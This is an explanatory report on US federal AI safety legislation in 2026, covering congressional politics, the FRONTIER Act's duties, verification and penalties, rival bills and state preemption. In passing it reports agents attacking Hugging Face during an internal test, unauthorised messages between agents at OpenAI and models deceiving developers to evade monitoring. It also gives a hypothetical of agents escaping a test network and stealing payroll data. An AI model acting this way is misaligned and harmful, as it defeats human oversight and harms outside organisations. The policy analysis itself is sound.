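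The DEFIANCE Act will expire unless the House acts before January 3. Both chambers would then have to start again without Richard Durbin, its Senate sponsor, who is retiring. Its prospects should still improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House schedule and Ocasio-Cortez says the White House seems open to the bill. Even if it passed, it would do little to frontier developers. Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026) reports that Laurel Lee, the Florida Republican who leads the bill with Ocasio-Cortez, stressed that it creates no right to sue a technology company.

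### One senator's objection

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent because no senator wanted to stop it. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act the same way on September 16, 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to install a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. Kennedy feared that AI able to improve itself might escape human control. He saw little chance of passing anything by the normal route. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quote him as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

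Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, which might apply to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay, Anews reported.

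Paul's question doesn't quite match the bill as Kennedy described it, because the duty would fall on the model's developer, not the doctor. But his broader worry is reasonable, because a hospital's prescription software may run on a frontier model and would stop working if the developer switched that model off.

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board. He had introduced it with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This time Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

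Cruz's other remarks that week are the best guide to why he objected. He chairs the Commerce Committee and was negotiating a different safety bill with Klobuchar. He said he wanted to advance that bill and was frustrated that the parties had not agreed on it. Warner's request would have bypassed both the negotiations and the committee, which is reason enough for a chair to object even if he favours some regulation. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, the danger that a model could cause mass casualties or enormous damage.

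Despite the objections, both bills could still go through committee and a recorded vote. Consent requests are also politically useful five weeks before an election because they put the objector on record.

### Which committee gets the bill?

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It covered federal research, cybersecurity, school curriculums, job training and safety rules for the largest models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, and any of them could have held it up.

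The sponsors therefore broke the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them, containing most of the package, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said that day. The sponsors put the safety rules in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped to get a hearing there in November and to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

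By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Splitting up the draft had helped the research and education measures get through committee, but it had also left the rules for frontier developers without popular provisions to help them pass.

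Some Democrats want to consolidate work on AI in a new committee. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee, a panel set up for a particular purpose, and withheld his endorsement in the race for majority leader while he pressed both candidates for a plan on AI. One of them, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, backed a joint committee, with members from both chambers, because AI affects so many areas of life. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that other senators were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Bernie Sanders, who is likely to chair the health and labour committee, did not commit himself, and Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

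Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a public position on a new committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. The House could create the committee in the rules it adopts in January.

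The chairs have an interest in keeping jurisdiction over AI, but they also have a practical argument against a new panel. Their staff already know the agencies and laws involved, and a new panel might simply add another stop for each bill. Much depends on the panel's powers. The House's select committee on China can investigate and recommend legislation, but it cannot send bills to the floor. An AI committee on that model could hold coherent hearings, but the Great American AI Act would still have to go to the same eight committees.

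### The failed Senate talks

The most serious attempt at a Senate compromise came in September 2026, when Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill under high pressure. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support.

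Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI developers' products and demand proof that the developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They also considered giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a model's release, along with limits on state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) attributed these details to a Senate aide and lobbyists, and could not determine what "reasonable" would mean. Thune said publicly that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without losing the AI race.

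The talks had stalled by September 29. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. The negotiators had been trying to settle the government's power over a model's release and the fate of state laws in the same bill. Either issue could have divided them, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

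Cruz could reach agreement on narrower subjects. His committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, which he wrote with Schatz, a sponsor of Warner's bill. The act would require AI companies to give parents control over how children use chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

The House had even less time. Ten members, three of them Republicans, wrote to its leaders on September 15 asking for urgent action on AI safeguards. Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the coming recess. Johnson instead cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). A few days before, he had told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write rules for frontier AI.

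### Lobbying and election money

AI companies are spending more on lobbying Congress. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), had $100 million to spend, ten times the most that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026. The super PAC's largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

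The group spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores in his 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had written New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. Even a candidate who wins has to raise money to answer such a campaign, and other politicians can see how much it costs. But some AI money supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards.

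Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* examined the five House members on a commission that Jeffries set up to draft the party's approach to AI. Leading the Future endorsed one of them, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Ron Conway, an investor and major backer of the group, and his wife gave $14,000 to Zoe Lofgren's campaign and $44,000 to her fundraising committee. Lofgren hopes to chair the House Science Committee. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups urged party leaders to choose committee chairs who refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

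These donations show whom the industry wants in office, but they don't prove that its money stopped any particular bill. Four of the five commissioners, including Gottheimer and Lofgren, have joined a new House group that promotes AI safety legislation. The industry has also lost some important votes despite its spending. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws that several large technology companies had supported. Lobbying may affect the wording of bills most, and outsiders have trouble tracing its influence there.

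### Trump's opposition

Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" on September 14, 2026. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reported. He also argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that new restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The first claim has some merit, since the FTC needed no new law to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic. But most existing powers apply after something has gone wrong, and they do not require developers to have models tested before release.

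Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoes a bill, an override will take up to 31 House Republicans and 11 of the 44 Senate Republicans, assuming every member votes and no Democrat defects.

Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defence bill that included the National AI Initiative Act, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. His reasons for the veto were unrelated to AI, and many Republicans were unwilling to lose the whole defence bill. But Republican support for a smaller bill can disappear after a veto. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a Colorado water pipeline bill that both chambers had passed without opposition.

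The new House group is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on November 19. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and seven of its 26 other founding members are Republicans, including Obernolte. They plan to endorse bipartisan bills, arrange briefings after AI incidents and involve members outside the relevant committees, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). A caucus is a voluntary group, so it cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Its eight Republicans are far fewer than the 31 who might be needed for an override, and membership does not commit them to defying Trump. The DEFIANCE Act has 35 Republican co-sponsors in the House, though some of them may not return in January.

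Public opinion might lead more Republicans in Congress to support safety bills. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 39% of Republican voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 65% of Democrats. But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may not care about model testing.

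Democrats could also write bills that Trump might sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that they might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill limited to those aims, but it could leave out the testing and incident reporting that safety advocates want most.

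## What would the leading bills require of frontier developers?

The most detailed safety proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet proposed, but says it may be too weak for safety advocates and too strong for big technology companies.

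Press coverage often confuses the bill with the June discussion draft that preceded it. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft's main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who would have had 15 days to report most safety incidents. The bill uses different revenue tests and allows 72 hours for reporting. It does contain four other widely reported figures, each with conditions: 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage, reviews every six months and penalties of $1 million a day.

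### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers add further duties.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or started to | A public report on each model it releases; incident reports |
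| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

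The totals include a developer's affiliates. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that spending counts regardless of how a company's accountants classify it, so a lab with low sales and very high spending can fall into a higher tier. The author expects the bill to reveal what Safe Superintelligence, a secretive lab valued at $32 billion, has been doing.

That may be optimistic, because a developer has to meet both tests. A lab that spent $5 billion but earned less than $50 million over three years would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a framework, audit or registration, and it would have to publish a report only when it released a model. If it never released one, its main duty would be to report incidents.

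Obernolte defends the thresholds as a way to concentrate on "the largest developers and most advanced models" without undermining innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This is a good reason to exempt a start-up with a small model, but it doesn't explain why the bill should exempt a lab with billions to spend and nothing to sell. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

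### What developers would have to publish

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
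- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A million separate small frauds would not count as a catastrophe either, because the harm must come from one incident.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. The developer could publish the report on the day of release, and the bill would not require government approval before the release.

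A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The developer would have to follow this framework, which would make a voluntary promise enforceable. A federal or state attorney general could sue over a departure such as OpenAI's release of a model in February without safeguards that its own framework prescribed.

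A developer could rewrite its framework to drop inconvenient parts, but the framework would still have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The developer would have 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons.

An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. It would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Reporting on internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

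### Independent verification organisations

Because a company can follow a bad safety plan perfectly, the bill would make very large developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough.

An applicant for a licence would have to submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for recommending fixes, and its plan for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem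 and recommended a sufficient remedy, but that the developer had not acted.

The IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff, access to systems and anything else it reasonably needed. It would therefore have a legal right to query an unreleased model, which the outside researchers at OpenAI lacked. A developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO's report would have to disclose any serious limit on its work.

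At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. The public would get a redacted copy.

The standard the IVO must apply is less clear. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 1,000. On a simple reading, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed about the June draft, concedes that the tests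 needed to call a model safe do not exist yet. Whether a model passes could therefore depend on which IVO assesses it.

The bill would not require a developer to fix the weaknesses identified in a report, however serious they were. It would penalise a company for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government about its response. The Commerce Secretary could intervene only if the risk were imminent.

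The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence, existing developers would have a year to hire an IVO. If the bill became law in mid-2027 and that licence followed in January 2028, developers might not sign the first contracts until January 2029.

### When developers would have to report an incident

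The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

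Only the second kind requires that harm has happened. A developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The bill does not define "loss of control", which could lead to disputes. A regulator might apply the term to the unauthorised messages between agents that OpenAI staff noticed in May. OpenAI could answer that the messages showed a fault in a test and that engineers could still have switched the agents off. Companies would have an incentive to choose the narrower reading, at least until the Under Secretary issued guidance.

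The reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, but Congress would get only anonymous, combined information once a year. If a developer's model attacked an organisation, the bill would not require the developer to warn that organisation.

### Penalties and suspension

A developer that broke the publication, reporting or verification rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, which is about a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion a year. The penalty for failing to register is smaller, at $10,000 a day.

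The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could both sue. But a federal suit would block or pause a state suit over the same violations, so a federal government that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and pursue it slowly.

The bill's strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary use a two-stage process to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

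1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable, but only on new findings.

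Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million per day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years. Orders would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, it could bring only constitutional claims, so it could lose the use of its best model for six weeks without a judge considering whether the evidence justified the provisional order. If the Secretary never issued a final order, a judge might never consider that question. But the bill bars the Secretary from issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts.

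The bill does not make clear how soon the Secretary could act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is "present", even if the disaster is years away. A court might well reject that reading, because it would give the word "imminent" almost no effect.

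### One incident under the bill

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been in force for two years. An imaginary developer called Halden has had revenue of $900 million and spent $4 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It is a large developer but not a very large one, so it has a published framework and a yearly auditor but no IVO. Its revenue of about $300 million a year would have put it below the main threshold in the June draft.

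On Monday morning, engineers testing an unreleased model see its agents sending messages outside the closed test network. At noon on Wednesday, they establish that the agents have entered a payroll company's servers and copied the bank details of 40,000 people.

Halden has until noon on Saturday to report a loss of control to the Under Secretary. A strict regulator might argue that the reporting period started on Monday, when the messages left the network. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because nobody is in imminent physical danger. The bill doesn't require Halden to tell the payroll company, though other laws or a contract might.

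If Halden waits until noon the following Wednesday, it is four days late and faces a penalty of up to $4 million. If Halden promised in its framework to disconnect test machines from the internet but didn't, that is a separate violation with its own daily penalty. The next yearly audit should reveal that failure, although the public version may omit the technical details.

To suspend the model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft alone would not be enough, but such a risk might exist if agents still at large had got into a power company's controls. If Halden were a very large developer and its IVO concluded that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to tell Halden and the Under Secretary, even if no catastrophe was close.

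### Can a developer hire its own examiner?

A verifier that depends on a few rich clients has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The pool of clients would be even smaller for IVOs, since only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue would need one. The bill bars developers from tying the yearly auditor's fee to the result, but it has no equivalent rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations.

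IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The immunity may help persuade qualified groups to take on the work, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

Supporters rely on licensing to keep IVOs honest. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, wants verifiers to compete on the quality of their methods and lose their licences when their work fails. The Washington Examiner op-ed adds that small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do the strongest independent work but depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that guaranteed access and paying clients could turn this work into a real profession.

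The argument for access is convincing, but the argument for competition is weaker because developers would choose their own IVO. Two provisions would help. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent. Having the government assign IVOs to developers would address the problem more directly, but the bill does not do this.

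Fathom wants the bill to let the government make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The lack of this power is probably the bill's most serious weakness, because an IVO could report the same flaw for years while the developer replied on time and changed nothing. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might push the company to act, but redactions could hide the details.

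The technology industry worries more about excessive regulation. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March that overly restrictive rules "not calibrated for risk" might face legal challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He was responding to the White House's legislative framework, not to the FRONTIER Act. The bill's sponsors can fairly answer that it puts the expensive duties on companies that can afford them and lets them release models without waiting for permission. The larger drawback may be that outsiders would gain access to trade secrets, a risk that security rules can limit but not remove.

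### How the other proposals differ

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government do the testing. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme. Fines for noncompliance would start at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million.

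The department would look for abilities such as self-replication, scheming and automated AI development. Within 360 days, it would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would also require the department to consider nationalisation if testing suggests that superintelligence is likely to emerge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, welcomed this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a sign that the senators took the danger seriously.

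Government testing would keep developers from picking their own examiners. But the Energy Department would face the same shortage of reliable tests, and it would have to compete with frontier developers for the people who could invent better ones.

| Proposal | Stage | Main requirement | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and licensed IVOs | Commerce Secretary |
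| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Taking part in Energy Department testing before release | Nobody on the strength of test results; only developers that refused to take part or to supply information would be barred from releasing models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Homeland Security Department |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate bill | A kill switch | The developer |
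| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | Federal government, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Testing, public reports and registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework | A renewable federal charter | Federal inspectors |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, addresses whether developers have a reliable way to stop a model when ordered to, which the FRONTIER Act largely leaves to them. The Homeland Security Department would issue the orders after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Lieu's website.

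The two House bills could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a court might have to decide whether Homeland Security could give orders at all.

Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Ted Cruz blocked in September, would create an AI safety board. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would allow a model of any capability, provided that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

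On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still seeking comments before finishing the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office. The outline closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, but it would let states adopt tougher rules.

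Democrat Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would change the industry far more. Companies would need a federal charter, renewable every 10 years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to get one. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that a chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both. Google, which owns both, would have to split them.

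### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, Politico reported on October 16, 2026. The company said it based the draft on a policy framework it published in June. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators examine them regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

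The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but for a shorter list of dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. The FRONTIER Act leaves that safeguard to regulators for IVOs. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

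The biggest difference is that the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an interest in this, since the administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders. It might also slow the response to an emergency, though federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to.

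Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the House sponsors' June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

Anthropic's approach may be stricter in one respect. Its June framework applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the draft keeps that test, it would cover developers of such models that have no AI revenue but budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

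### Trahan's planned revision

Trahan's changes would address several of these complaints. On November 19 she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reports. This is close to what Fathom asked for, since the government would no longer have to wait for an imminent catastrophe. The revision would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and preserve stronger state laws. Trahan has not released the full text.

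According to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, she also wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The original bill partly covers this by requiring developers to report the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and an IVO to assess those risks. But it does not specifically require developers to disclose how much of their research AI is doing, or whether people still check the results.

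Such a rule will be hard to write. Developers already use AI for much of their programming, so a broad definition would cover almost everything they do. A narrow definition might not apply until people had largely stopped supervising the work. By then, an auditor who came every six months could find that the model under review had already been replaced.

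## Can Washington override state AI laws?

The FRONTIER Act would regulate companies that California, New York and Illinois already regulate. Whether those state laws survive depends mainly on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it or that Congress chose to displace. Congress could override most state AI laws by statute but has not done so. President Trump has tried to weaken them by executive order, a much less powerful tool.

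### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption comes in three main kinds:

- **Express preemption.** Congress states in a statute which state laws it is displacing. Lawsuits then turn on how far the wording reaches.
- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, though it let California block new reactors for economic reasons.
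- **Conflict preemption.** A company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause, and they call the weighing of burdens against benefits *Pike* balancing, after the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*.

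Technology companies often argue that a state is regulating work done elsewhere. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, and nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the farmers' challenge, ruling that large practical effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law invalid.

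An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The president cannot use one to make law unless Congress or the Constitution has given him that power. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws therefore does not preempt, repeal or invalidate any of them, as Mondaq's *March 2026* explains.

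### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

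In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. Lau and colleagues report that SB 813 sets up a state system for certifying independent AI evaluators and AB 1405 sets up one for registering AI auditors. If Congress created its own licensed verifiers, California could end up running a parallel system.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours.

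Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Most of the act's duties, including the audits, start on January 1, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Only a ban on false statements and a yearly disclosure of ownership and contact details start in 2027.

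Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers, and the businesses using their systems, to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments. It mainly requires businesses to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, to explain bad outcomes and to offer human review.

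### Washington's attempts to stop them

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. It was a reconciliation bill, which must stick to budget matters, so senators turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving broadband money. Tennessee had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. One of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz but then abandoned the deal. She moved to strike the moratorium altogether, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

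The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to lose. But supporters then also failed to get it into a defence bill, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. It could challenge laws on grounds including that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

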